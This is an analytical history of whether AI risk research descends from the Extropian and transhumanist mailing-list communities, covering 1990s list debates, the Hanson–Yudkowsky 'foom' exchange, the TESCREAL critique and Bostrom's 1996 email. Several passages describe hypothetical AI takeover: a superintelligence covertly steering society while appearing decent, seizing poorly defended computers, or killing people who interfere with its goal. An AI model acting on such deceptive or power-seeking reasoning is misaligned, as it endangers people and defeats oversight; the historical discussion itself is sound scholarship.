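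"Influence" describes this change more accurately than "conversion." Karnofsky had accepted since at least 2011 that AI might end humanity, but he later changed how highly he ranked the problem and whom he trusted to work on it. He said that Bostrom's book and the letter had influenced him.

GiveWell is not known to have taken anything from the transhumanist groups when Karnofsky and Hassenfeld founded it, and Karnofsky's first documented contact with the Singularity Institute came three years later. Open Philanthropy's AI programme, however, took ideas from Bostrom and the institute, and Muehlhauser later joined the programme's staff. The programme therefore descends partly from the older groups, although the organization that housed it does not.

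Given this history, the two organizations' conclusions about AI should together count for more than one opinion but less than two independent ones. Open Philanthropy was a careful judge and had been sceptical before it agreed with the institute that AI was a priority. But Karnofsky had been talking with the institute's supporters since 2010, and in 2016 he warned that close relationships among people working on the same cause greatly increased the risk of losing objectivity, as Quillette reports.

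## Extropians and transhumanists who took other paths

Karnofsky came round to AI risk with no known transhumanist past, while some longtime transhumanists never took up the subject, or studied it and decided that the danger was small. They include several of the best-known Extropians, though such people should be rare among committed members if belonging to the group produced concern about AI. People on the Extropians' mailing list were already disagreeing about the danger in 1996.

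### What the list said about AI danger in the 1990s

Robin Hanson had suggested that the police would hunt down an AI that misbehaved. Bostrom replied on 3 September 1996, in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, that this might work for a moderately clever machine, which people could switch off. But transhumanists usually imagined a machine a million times faster than a brain. Such a machine might steer a whole society through subtle suggestions while appearing decent. If only one existed and it was malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

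Two people answered the same day. Dan Clemmensen thought the machine would need only weeks, because it could add computing power to itself and use its greater intelligence to improve itself again. In a message also headed *Re: Thinking about the future...*, Clemmensen (1996) added that even without malice, the machine would probably destroy humanity "as a side effect" unless it actively aimed to preserve it. The Singularity Institute later became known for a very similar argument. Clemmensen made his twelve weeks before Yudkowsky posted his letter promising faster thought and freedom from pain, yet he is not among the known staff of either institute.

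The other reply, from Forste (1996) in *Thinking about the future*, was calmer. He accepted that a superintelligence could destroy civilization but doubted that it would keep wanting to. In most people, the desire for money, sex and influence outweighs any taste for violence, and he expected a machine with many projects to find cooperation with humans similarly useful. He wondered if he was "being an ostrich" and asked for counterarguments. Clemmensen had sent one two hours earlier, pointing out that a machine that merely ignored people could still kill them. Forste's argument also works only while people have something the machine needs.

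That November, Burkhead (1996), in *Transforming Ourselves*, compared intelligent machines to governments and corporations, which people also create and cannot always control. According to Musick (1996), in *Transforming Ourselves*, Burkhead considered some businesses more intelligent than himself and did not feel threatened by them. Musick thought Burkhead had not looked far enough ahead. The next day Max M (1996), in *Re: Transforming Ourselves*, rejected a prediction that advanced machines would find ordinary humans more wasteful than people find murderous psychopaths. In July 1998 Hara Ra (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, quoted a member who thought nobody could predict what a superintelligence would want, but that "the potential benefit is worth the risk". Hara Ra suggested that humans merge with the machines.

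Yudkowsky and Bostrom had the most revealing argument, in December 1998. Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would automatically be moral, so he wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted a machine that would search for the correct values, because programmed values might contain an error that grew as the machine improved itself. A rigid definition of "human", for example, might oblige it to keep people alive and bored forever. He also thought that delay always made matters worse, and compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop.

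Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should climb onto the truck early and "try to get into the driver's seat". He proposed a safeguard that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the machine's other laws, and he hoped to write a paper over Christmas on controlling a superintelligence. Yudkowsky already saw how badly a mistaken goal could turn out, but he took this as a reason not to choose a goal. Both men belonged to the same list and used the same concepts, but only Bostrom then held the view that both became known for.

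These messages show that members knew the arguments about danger, but they don't show how much attention those arguments received. *Extropians*, the subject index for August 2000, covers 1,633 messages. Perhaps twenty of its more than 200 subject lines mention AI, robots or the Singularity. Others concern gun laws, genetically modified trees, life extension, copyright and the safety of tofu. Subject lines are a rough guide because conversations drift, and August 2000 was only one month, but a group focused on AI risk would very likely have mentioned AI in a larger share of them.

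### More, Finney, Szabo and Dai

The comparison group has six people. More, Finney, Szabo and Dai come from the Extropians, and Ben Goertzel led the association that Bostrom had co-founded. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is a less certain case, because people sometimes assume he had the same background. These six can show that other paths existed, but because all of them are well known, they can't show what share of members took those paths.

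| Name | Strongest documented tie | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Max More | Founder of the Extropy Institute | Officer |
| Hal Finney | Extropians list | Regular poster |
| Nick Szabo | Wikipedia's list of notable members | Not searched |
| Wei Dai | Started threads on the Extropians list, 1997–2003 | Regular poster |
| Ben Goertzel | Chair of Humanity+ by October 2010 | Officer |
| Shane Legg | Spoke to a British transhumanist group in October 2009 | SL4 and Extropians lists not searched |

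Nobody had a stronger tie to the Extropians than More. When Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay in 1998, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He did not doubt that AI would reach human level, but saw no reason why it should then leap far ahead. Even a very fast mind would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or centuries. He disputed the speed of the change, which was the main reason for alarm, but did not deny that machines could become very powerful.

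More took a different path from Yudkowsky. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the cryonics company Alcor. He later led the company. He also proposed the Proactionary Principle, a reply to the precautionary principle, under which people should count the harm done by restricting a technology as well as the harm the technology might do. His post at Alcor and the principle still need dated sources before they can go into his entry.

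More recently, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reported on a debate that included More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the extropian movement. Yudkowsky still regarded advanced AI as a major existential risk, while other participants stressed the existential risk of not building it.

Finney, Szabo and Dai are best known for their work on digital money, and people often name all three as possible inventors of Bitcoin. A historian of Bitcoin could write an equally persuasive origin story starting from the same mailing list. In 1995 Szabo was one of seven Extropians who forecast when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines would reproduce by consuming asteroids. His opinion of AI risk in those years is not established. Finney did question the Singularity in 1998. Yudkowsky had described machines that design better machines, and Finney asked, "But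 better at what?" (quoted in J. Maxwell Legg, 1998, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*).

Dai is harder to classify. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists him on the Cypherpunks list, a forum about cryptography and privacy, from 1994 to 1996. He was on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and Less Wrong from 2009. On Less Wrong he worked with others on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which the Singularity Institute's circle wanted for designing safe AI. He is not known to have held a post at either institute, so by employment he belongs with the people who took other paths, though his writing suggests that he took both paths.

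### Goertzel and Legg

Goertzel wrote about the Extropians as an outsider in September 2000. He had exchanged ideas with several of them but knew only one well, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko. He was most troubled by their attitude to people whom technology might leave behind. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he called an Extropian hero, as telling the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that it did not matter what people did, since robots would leave them behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel allowed that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but the remark still shows that someone could share the later forecast of human extinction without regarding it as a disaster.

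The next month, Brian Atkins told the Extropians list that Yudkowsky was "working on" Goertzel and might get him to think more about friendly AI, in a message that Yudkowsky (2000) quoted in *Re: \`friendly AI' research*. The effort only half succeeded. By October 2010 Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute and was chair of Humanity+, whose board included the Singularity Institute's president, Michael Vassar. But that month IEET, a technology-ethics institute, published his essay rejecting what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". He also said that the only Singularity Institute research he had ever directed was the OpenCog project.

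The Scary Idea was that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel could not find a careful argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose them.
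3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff" that people could not stop.
4. A hard takeoff would probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist, unless its builders had proved its design friendly.

He found the first premise plausible. He replied to the second that human values had changed throughout history and seemed fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. On the fourth, he did not think anyone could yet estimate the odds. He also doubted that anyone could feasibly prove the safety of a machine efficient enough to build.

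Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but he worried more about malicious people using early versions of it. He still wanted researchers to build simple AIs, such as "artificial toddlers", and study their ethics before deciding whether to go further. He also stressed that people die every day from diseases that AI might cure. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" had weighed a similar loss from delay and put safety first. Both men hoped for a transhuman future, but Goertzel gave more weight to people now alive and thought catastrophe less likely.

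Goertzel (2015) later answered both Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*, a paper with the same main title as Bostrom's book. The paper came out in the old transhumanist journal that had published Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk, so both sides appeared there.

Legg's documented tie to transhumanism is much weaker than Goertzel's, but he was more worried. On 31 October 2009 he spoke about machine superintelligence to about 50 people at a meeting of the British group UKH+. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that the last of Legg's 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. The talk does not show that Legg was a member of UKH+, and establishing whether he belonged to SL4 would require searching its archive by sender. He won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, so the institute's circle knew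 his work.

In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He said the chance that humanity would die out within a year of its arrival might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that researchers could make AI safe in the abstract before they understood how it would work. In 2009 he had argued against relying on a single project to build a provably safe machine, and preferred an organization that would back several promising teams.

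### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky are a closer comparison, because both had been on the Extropians list and held posts at the institutes. In late 2008 they argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". The Singularity Institute, under its new name, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

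Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use some tools to improve others, so a company might find a set of tools that improve one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements secret until it can produce things so cheaply that it dominates most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

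Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a large head start in what Hanson considered the century's most powerful technology, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He saw no more reason to expect a small group of AIs to take over the world than to expect UberTool to do so.

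Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead of the rest. Shared standards and leaked information help the others catch up. He thought this was why farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest form of life, which seems to have eliminated every rival. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also thought an AI might seize poorly defended computers and defend them against its rivals.

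Hanson and Yudkowsky also meant different things by "friendly". Hanson had used the word to describe the worry that one competitor would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky thought a machine could dominate everyone and still be friendly if its final goals were benevolent, so he cared more about the winner's goals than about which competitor won.

The Engelbart example is good evidence against sudden takeovers by human teams, but weaker evidence about machines that can redesign their own thinking, because Engelbart's tools did not much change the people who used them. Yudkowsky's comparison with the human brain is no more conclusive, since the brain took over only once, under very different conditions. Hanson had made a related objection in 1998, pointing out that people make the easiest improvements first and that later ones get harder. After ten years of discussion the two men still disagreed,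 and they debated the question again in person in 2011. They did agree about cryonics, and one of Hanson's posts in the book is called "We Agree: Get Froze".

### How many authors joined the two institutes

The strict rule for the list's forward share counts only people on the Singularity Institute and FHI rosters who posted to the list under their full name before taking up their positions. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Bostrom and Hanson meet it. These four are 0.2% of the roughly 2,000 authors in the original archive.

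Two more people qualify if testimony also counts. Sabine Atkins said she had posted a few times under her maiden name before the institute opened, and Bostrom remembered Sandberg as a regular. That brings the share to six in 2,000, or 0.3%. This is a minimum, because nobody has checked the full list of authors against the staff lists. But only 37 people are so far known to have held positions at the two institutes, including provisional cases. Even if all 37 had posted, the share would be under 2%.

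The famous members give a very different impression, but they are famous partly because of their AI risk work. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats Wikipedia's eleven notable names, and four of those people (36%) held posts at one of the institutes: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler. Ray Kurzweil would be a fifth (45%) if a better source confirms that he was an adviser. Someone who knew only these names would conclude that the list led naturally to AI risk work.

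Searching by name can misidentify people or miss them. A search for "Legg" finds J. Maxwell Legg, a different person from Shane Legg, complaining in 1998 about economists and old boy networks. "Max M" was apparently not Max More. Requiring a full name avoids these mistakes but misses people mentioned only by first name. *Re: META: List Focus* (Bradbury, 2001) mentions an "Anders", probably Sandberg, who had measured how chatty the list was. Some members also changed their names. Some dates are wrong too, with messages in the August 2000 index dated as late as 2036.

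Early members are especially easy to miss. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of an ancient library. People who left before the surviving archive begins are not counted among the 2,000, or among the six if they later joined an institute.

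Many of the 2,000 were not Extropians in any strong sense. Brian Atkins (2001), in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians*, appealed to "the apparently few actual Extropians" still on the list to educate the newcomers. If, for illustration, there had been only 200 committed members and all six had been among them, 97% of the committed members would still have gone elsewhere.

### Ideas that lasted and positions that did not

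Several subjects from the list became part of later work on AI risk. The Extropians took the ideas of the Singularity and self-improving machines from Good and Vinge, developed them, and passed them on. Hanson (1994), however, made an original contribution on mind uploading, or brain emulation, with *If Uploads Come First*, published in the movement's own magazine. He predicted that uploads would reproduce quickly, that wages would fall, and that most uploads would value their lives even when those lives were hard or short. FHI held a workshop on brain emulation 13 years later, and Hanson returned to the subject in the 2008 debate.

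The word "singleton" is more precise evidence, because few outsiders used it. It means a single agent or authority powerful enough to decide the world's most important questions. Yudkowsky used it in his December 1998 message to Bostrom, and titled one of his posts in the 2008 debate "Singletons Rule OK".

Early versions of some thought experiments also came from this circle. In 1998 Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was turning the universe into as many park benches as possible. His point was that high intelligence does not guarantee a worthwhile goal. In October 2000, Yudkowsky reported Minsky's example of a machine that is told to solve a famous math problem and might kill everyone to stop them from interfering. Minsky had heard Yudkowsky speak about friendly AI at a Foresight gathering that year, but this does not show that he read the list or got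 the example from it.

The Extropians' politics did not pass on in the same way. In 2000 Goertzel thought the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. By 2014 only a quarter of Less Wrong's survey respondents were libertarians. Bostrom's plan for controlling a superintelligence already relied on democratic decisions in 1998. In Goertzel's summary, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* favoured heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps restricting it to government-approved researchers. Goertzel was criticizing the book, so he may have overstated its position, but such a policy would directly contradict the Extropian principle of spontaneous order.

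The belief that faster progress would be safer also never became a common position. Yudkowsky held it in 1998 but had abandoned it by 2004, when his institute wanted proof of safety before it built anything. Goertzel still thought in 2010 that it would be "an extremely bad idea" to hold back AI because of speculative dangers. By then he chaired Humanity+, so someone at the head of the organized transhumanist movement was defending the more optimistic view.

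## Claims of descent tested premise by premise

Writers who call AI risk research a descendant of transhumanism usually begin with the transhumanist groups its founders belonged to. Bostrom and the founders of the Singularity Institute indisputably belonged to such groups. But More and Goertzel had similar ties and thought the danger from AI was overstated. Anyone claiming descent therefore has to explain how a founder's past shaped what an institution believed years later.

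### From membership to descent

Written out in full, the usual argument has four premises:

1. The founders belonged to an earlier group.
2. They carried that group's commitments with them.
3. Their institutions kept those commitments.
4. People who joined later inherited them.

The argument's conclusion is that the whole field descends from the earlier group. Membership records can establish the first premise with little other evidence, but they give much less support to the other premises.

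| Premise | Evidence it needs | What membership records contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The founders belonged | Dated messages, charters, membership rolls | Nearly everything |
| They carried the commitments | Their stated aims before and after, set beside the group's own principles | Proof that they had the opportunity |
| Their institutions kept them | Mission statements, research programmes, budgets and hiring rules over time | The names of the people in charge |
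| Later members inherited them | Surveys or interviews of newcomers, and of similar people outside the field | The number who came from elsewhere |

Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴). The conclusion could still be true if a premise is false, since newcomers can pick up a movement's ideas from a website, as Muehlhauser did. In that case, the evidence for the conclusion is what newcomers read, and the founders' memberships add little.

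Anyone making this argument also has to specify which commitments they mean. Yudkowsky's institute still believed that a self-improving machine would decide humanity's future but was no longer in a hurry to build one, so the third premise holds for the first commitment but not the second.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, published the best-known claim of descent in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that humanity's descendants will merge with machines and remake the universe. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is one of the most important things anyone can do.

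Torres explained the acronym's origin in a public conversation with Gebru, which Truthdig published as a transcript titled *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Whenever they mentioned Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, knew Goertzel and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Other people needed similar explanations, so they invented a word to save space. Gebru had wanted to write about eugenics from the start.

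The paper is mainly about why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities, and only partly about where AI risk research came from. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, much of the motive for AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres place people who warn about AGI in the same movement as those rushing to build it, because both expect a technological paradise if things go well.

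*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that Gebru and Torres worked from leading figures' own writings, investigative journalism about money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources suit a history of ideas, but they don't provide a full list of members, so they can't show how typical the leading figures were. One heading in the summary covers both the claim that the seven communities have "significant overlap" today and the claim that the ideologies "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics", the movement that began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century.

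The seven ideologies do overlap among the early AI risk groups, but they can't all be those groups' ancestors. Globaia, which has condensed the paper into a dataset for general readers, dates rationalism to 2009, the modern form of cosmism to a manifesto Goertzel published in 2010, effective altruism to 2011 and longtermism to the late 2010s. The Singularity Institute opened in 2000 and FHI in 2005, so only transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism are old enough to have shaped either. Torres points out that there were longtermists before anyone coined the word in 2017. Bostrom was one, but that makes FHI a source of longtermism rather than a product of it.

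Torres also defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Near the beginning, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it means "anyone who’s linked to more than one of these ideologies". A person can be linked to an ideology without endorsing it, so changing the definition moves the argument from the first premise to the second without new evidence.

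In an interview, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023), Torres recalled criticizing transhumanism in the mid-2000s and then becoming "a sort of transhumanist" because the technologies seemed inevitable. Torres was also a longtermist for many years and now considers the whole movement dangerous. The looser definition, for example, would have covered Torres throughout the longtermist years, but no one could have used it to predict the change of mind.

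For the claim about AGI companies, Torres names both the profit motive and TESCREAL ideology as causes. Torres told Sirius that Demis Hassabis attended many transhumanist conferences before he co-founded DeepMind, and that Shane Legg received $100,000 from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, though the prize was actually $10,000. Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind, which Torres mentions in the article on the acronym, is better evidence than the conferences or the prize, because an investor helps bring a company into existence. The investment shows that a supporter of AI risk research funded a company building AGI, but not what the company's founders believed.

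Sirius asked whether most owners and programmers in Silicon Valley would embrace the whole bundle. Torres agreed that many would not even use the word "transhumanism", but had a "strong suspicion" that they were surrounded by such ideas. A survey could test that suspicion.

### From Julian Huxley to the Extropians

Shared members cannot connect the Extropians to the early eugenicists. The main link in Gebru and Torres's account is Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He died in 1975, thirteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

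In the conversation with Gebru, Torres described the steps from eugenics to transhumanism. The first eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by encouraging people with traits they valued to have children and discouraging others. Some of them then asked why they should stop at the best possible human when a superior species might be possible. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter individuals directly. Modern transhumanism appeared in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when its founders combined the goal of a superior species with the new methods. Gebru was surprised by how "direct" the link to eugenics was.

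Huxley was clearly committed to eugenics, since he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's dataset places his development of transhumanism in those years, which can't be quite right if he had already set out the idea in 1957. That error hardly matters to the argument, but the 31 years between Huxley's essay and the first issue of *Extropy* are a much bigger problem, because somebody must have passed the idea on in between.

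It would be enough to show descent if Max More or Tom Bell had cited Huxley in an early issue, recalled reading him before 1988, or learned from a teacher who had known him. A transhumanist naming Huxley as a forerunner decades later would be much weaker evidence, because movements often choose their ancestors in retrospect. Torres's reference entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and gives it "roots" in eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. "Roots" is a more cautious word than "direct", but the entry still doesn't identify who passed what to whom.

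Torres also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Huxley. Many scholars call the transhumanist programme "liberal eugenics", because individuals or parents would choose the improvements rather than have the state impose them. If using technology to improve inherited traits is enough to count as eugenics, transhumanism is a form of it regardless of what More had read. This is a claim about classification, and people can reasonably disagree over whether free choice makes the practice different in kind. Torres thinks a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom.

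The Extropians probably did not inherit their politics from the eugenics movement. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century often relied on the state, which in several countries sterilized people by force. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes the Extropians as anarchists who urged one another to avoid tax, dreamed of an offshore colony and regarded the US Food and Drug Administration as their greatest enemy. A critic can accept all this and still argue that the ranking of people by intelligence survived the change of politics.

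That answer needs a marker that is rare outside eugenics, just as the word "singleton" was rare outside the Extropians' circle. IQ is a poor marker because psychologists, schools and armies have used it for about a century. Gebru and Torres cite a scoring system, described by the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on members of the community. People with an IQ below 120 lost points, as did those who worked on global poverty or climate change. The system is direct evidence of how somebody at the Centre thought of ranking people, but the Centre could have taken the use of IQ from almost anywhere.

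"Dysgenic" is a better marker, since few people outside the eugenic tradition use the word. Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children and lower average intelligence over time. He gave the danger little weight, because measured IQ had been rising for decades and he expected other developments to make the issue moot long before natural selection could have much effect. Still, a eugenicists' worry appears in a founding paper of the field, though only as a minor item, and how it got there is unknown. This is stronger evidence for Gebru and Torres's claim than Huxley's presidency is.

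### Bostrom's email of 1996

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote to the Extropians mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He offered the claim as an example of blunt speech but added that he thought it was true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. Torres found the email in the archive, and it became public in January 2023.

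Torres is partly right in reporting that Bostrom apologized for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence. In the apology he posted that month, Bostrom repudiated the whole email as disgusting, not just the slur, and recalled that he had apologized on the list within 24 hours of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care could lead to differences in cognitive ability, and that this was deeply unfair. But he never called the original claim false. He said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and left the question to others. Soon afterwards he complained on his website of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes", which Torres takes as a reference to Bostrom's critics.

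The email is good evidence of what Bostrom was willing to assert in 1996. In 2023 he said it had not represented his views even then, but that is hard to reconcile with his statement in the email that he believed the claim. Judging his views in later decades requires evidence from those decades, such as the apology and the paragraph on dysgenic pressures.

One message shows less about a list with some 2,000 authors. According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres also cite other messages from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and messages from members who feared that the media would call transhumanists racists or neo-Nazis. The subject therefore came up more than once. The fears about the media are ambiguous, because people can worry about a bad reputation without objecting to the opinions that cause it. The archive is now searchable, so someone could read the whole thread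 and count how many people agreed with the message, objected to it or ignored it. That would reveal more about the list than its worst message does.

FHI opened nine years after the email. To show that the institute kept the email's attitude, a critic would need evidence from the institute itself, such as its publications on enhancement, its treatment of applicants or the recollections of staff. FHI employed several researchers with no known connection to the Extropians list, and there is no reason to suppose they knew about the email. But Bostrom directed the institute for its whole existence, so his opinions mattered more there than anyone else's, and it was fair to ask about them.

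### Existential risk and the posthuman future

The concept of existential risk is Gebru and Torres's best evidence for the second and third premises. Bostrom's main definition in 2002 was extinction or a permanent loss of potential, so Torres went too far in telling Sirius that the term originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilization. But one of Bostrom's four categories, "crunches", covered futures in which people survive and never become posthuman, so he did count the failure of the transhumanist project as a catastrophe in itself.

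The argument therefore rests on Bostrom having written a transhumanist goal into a concept and then founded an institute that studied it, not on his memberships. The fourth premise remains open, because a researcher who joined in 2012 to stop an AI from killing people could use the concept every day without caring whether anyone became posthuman.

R. U. Sirius edited *h+*, the magazine of Humanity+, from 2007 to 2010, so he was well placed to see how widely transhumanists shared the idea. He told Torres that he seldom came across people at the time who would sacrifice those now alive for the sake of imaginary future people. He said they mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements, or immortality if they wanted to go "really far out", and regarded uploaded minds as very speculative. He did not say that nobody worried about dangerous AI.

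Torres agreed with him, and believed the early transhumanists were thinking mostly of themselves, because a posthuman civilization that arrived soon enough might let them live forever. During the 2000s, some of them realized how many people the future could contain and shifted their moral emphasis to those people.

If Sirius and Torres are right, most of the wider movement didn't have this commitment, so the founders of AI risk research can't simply have brought it from there. A smaller circle developed it, with Bostrom at the centre. Sirius was recalling conversations from more than a decade earlier, though, among the people around one magazine. Bostrom had published "Astronomical Waste" four years before Sirius became editor, and SL4 had discussed existential risk since 2000.

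Sirius also found the movement's politics more varied than he had expected. When Humanity+ asked him to start the magazine, he admitted at a meeting that he was "a leftist with a libertarian streak". One person replied that he was too, and another was unsure even about the libertarian streak. Torres accepted that such people existed, but thought they had little influence compared with Bostrom. The term TESCREAL was meant partly to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movement, which Torres believes have become the most influential.

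That is a poor way to establish what a group's members had in common, because it sets aside the members who differed, though it may be a sensible way to choose what to criticize. Taillandier's finding that transhumanists held several visions of the posthuman future raises the same problem for every version of the second premise, because knowing only that a founder was a transhumanist doesn't tell us which vision the founder brought to the field. She also describes a turn within transhumanism itself from boundless expansion to existential threat, so even a field that did descend from the movement need not have inherited its original optimism.

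### Ozy Brennan on shared premises

The effective altruist writer Ozy Brennan objects mainly to the second premise. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the concept helps outsiders follow arguments in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticize rulers.

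Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about AI and still reject transhumanism. Brennan also notes that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive well before 2100. If they are right about the date, the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act, even without counting trillions of future minds. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research without sharing the vision of the future that supposedly lies behind such proposals.

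This is a good answer to anyone who infers a person's beliefs from the people they associate with. Its factual support is weaker, because Brennan calls effective altruists who reject transhumanism "not uncommon" but doesn't say how many there are. One of the four shared assumptions, that humanity's descendants *should* settle the stars, is also a value, and it is just the kind of commitment that Gebru and Torres describe. A survey could ask people who joined the field after 2010 whether they hold this value and where they first encountered it.

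Brennan's reply does not address the claim of descent from eugenics or dispute that the communities overlap. A reader could accept the whole reply and still accept most of the first premise.

### One mailing list and three movements

Jon Evans makes the most ambitious claim for the Extropians list. His series begins with Yudkowsky, whom he calls "a teenage supergenius", joining the list in the 1990s. Evans writes in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (2022) that this "odd seed" led, by way of the Harry Potter story, to effective altruism, the AI risk movement, some strange cults and Bitcoin.

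The claim that Bitcoin descends from the Extropians rests on overlapping membership. Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 3*, observes that many of the cryptography enthusiasts known as cypherpunks were also Extropians. He says this is why the person most closely connected with Bitcoin's unknown inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, is dead but, "some would argue", not entirely. He evidently means Hal Finney, whose body Alcor froze in 2014.

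Admirers tell a similar story. *The Future Is Extropian* (Axios, 2025) traces Bitcoin, AGI research, rationalism and the study of existential risk to the list, where people from different fields tested one another's ideas. It credits the list's culture for these successes. If the culture was responsible, other mailing lists of the period with similar members but different habits should have produced less.

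A history of descent like this is easy to tell but hard to test, because it starts with famous results and works back to something they share. Very few of the list's authors founded anything that people now remember. Evans's claim becomes testable once we specify what evidence would count against it, and that evidence differs for each of the three movements.

Most of effective altruism's founders reached their main ideas by another route, which weakens the claim that the movement descends from the list. Ord's early contact with Bostrom is one documented link between the two, but effective altruism must have had at least one other source.

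AI risk fits the claim much better. The list connected Yudkowsky with Brian Atkins, who paid for his research, though Yudkowsky had first learned of the Singularity elsewhere. Without the list, he might well have had the same ideas but not an institute. Evidence that another donor was ready to support him in 2000 would weaken the claim considerably.

The claim that Bitcoin descends from the Extropians can be tested by comparing them with cypherpunks who were not Extropians. If those cypherpunks contributed as much to digital money, membership in the Extropians explains little, and the cypherpunks are the better candidates for Bitcoin's ancestors. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed a form of digital cash in the early 1980s, before the Extropians list existed. The paper that introduced Bitcoin does cite a proposal by Wei Dai, an Extropian regular, but Dai was also a cypherpunk, so the citation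 doesn't favor either group.

The overlap could also be incidental, if anyone curious about both cryptography and AI would have ended up on one of a few mailing lists. To rule this out, a researcher would have to count how many later movements drew their founders from the Extropians list and how many from another list of the same size and period.

### Eugenic ancestry as an explanation of present research

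The most recent restatement, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), uses the claim of descent to explain what AI safety researchers leave out. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

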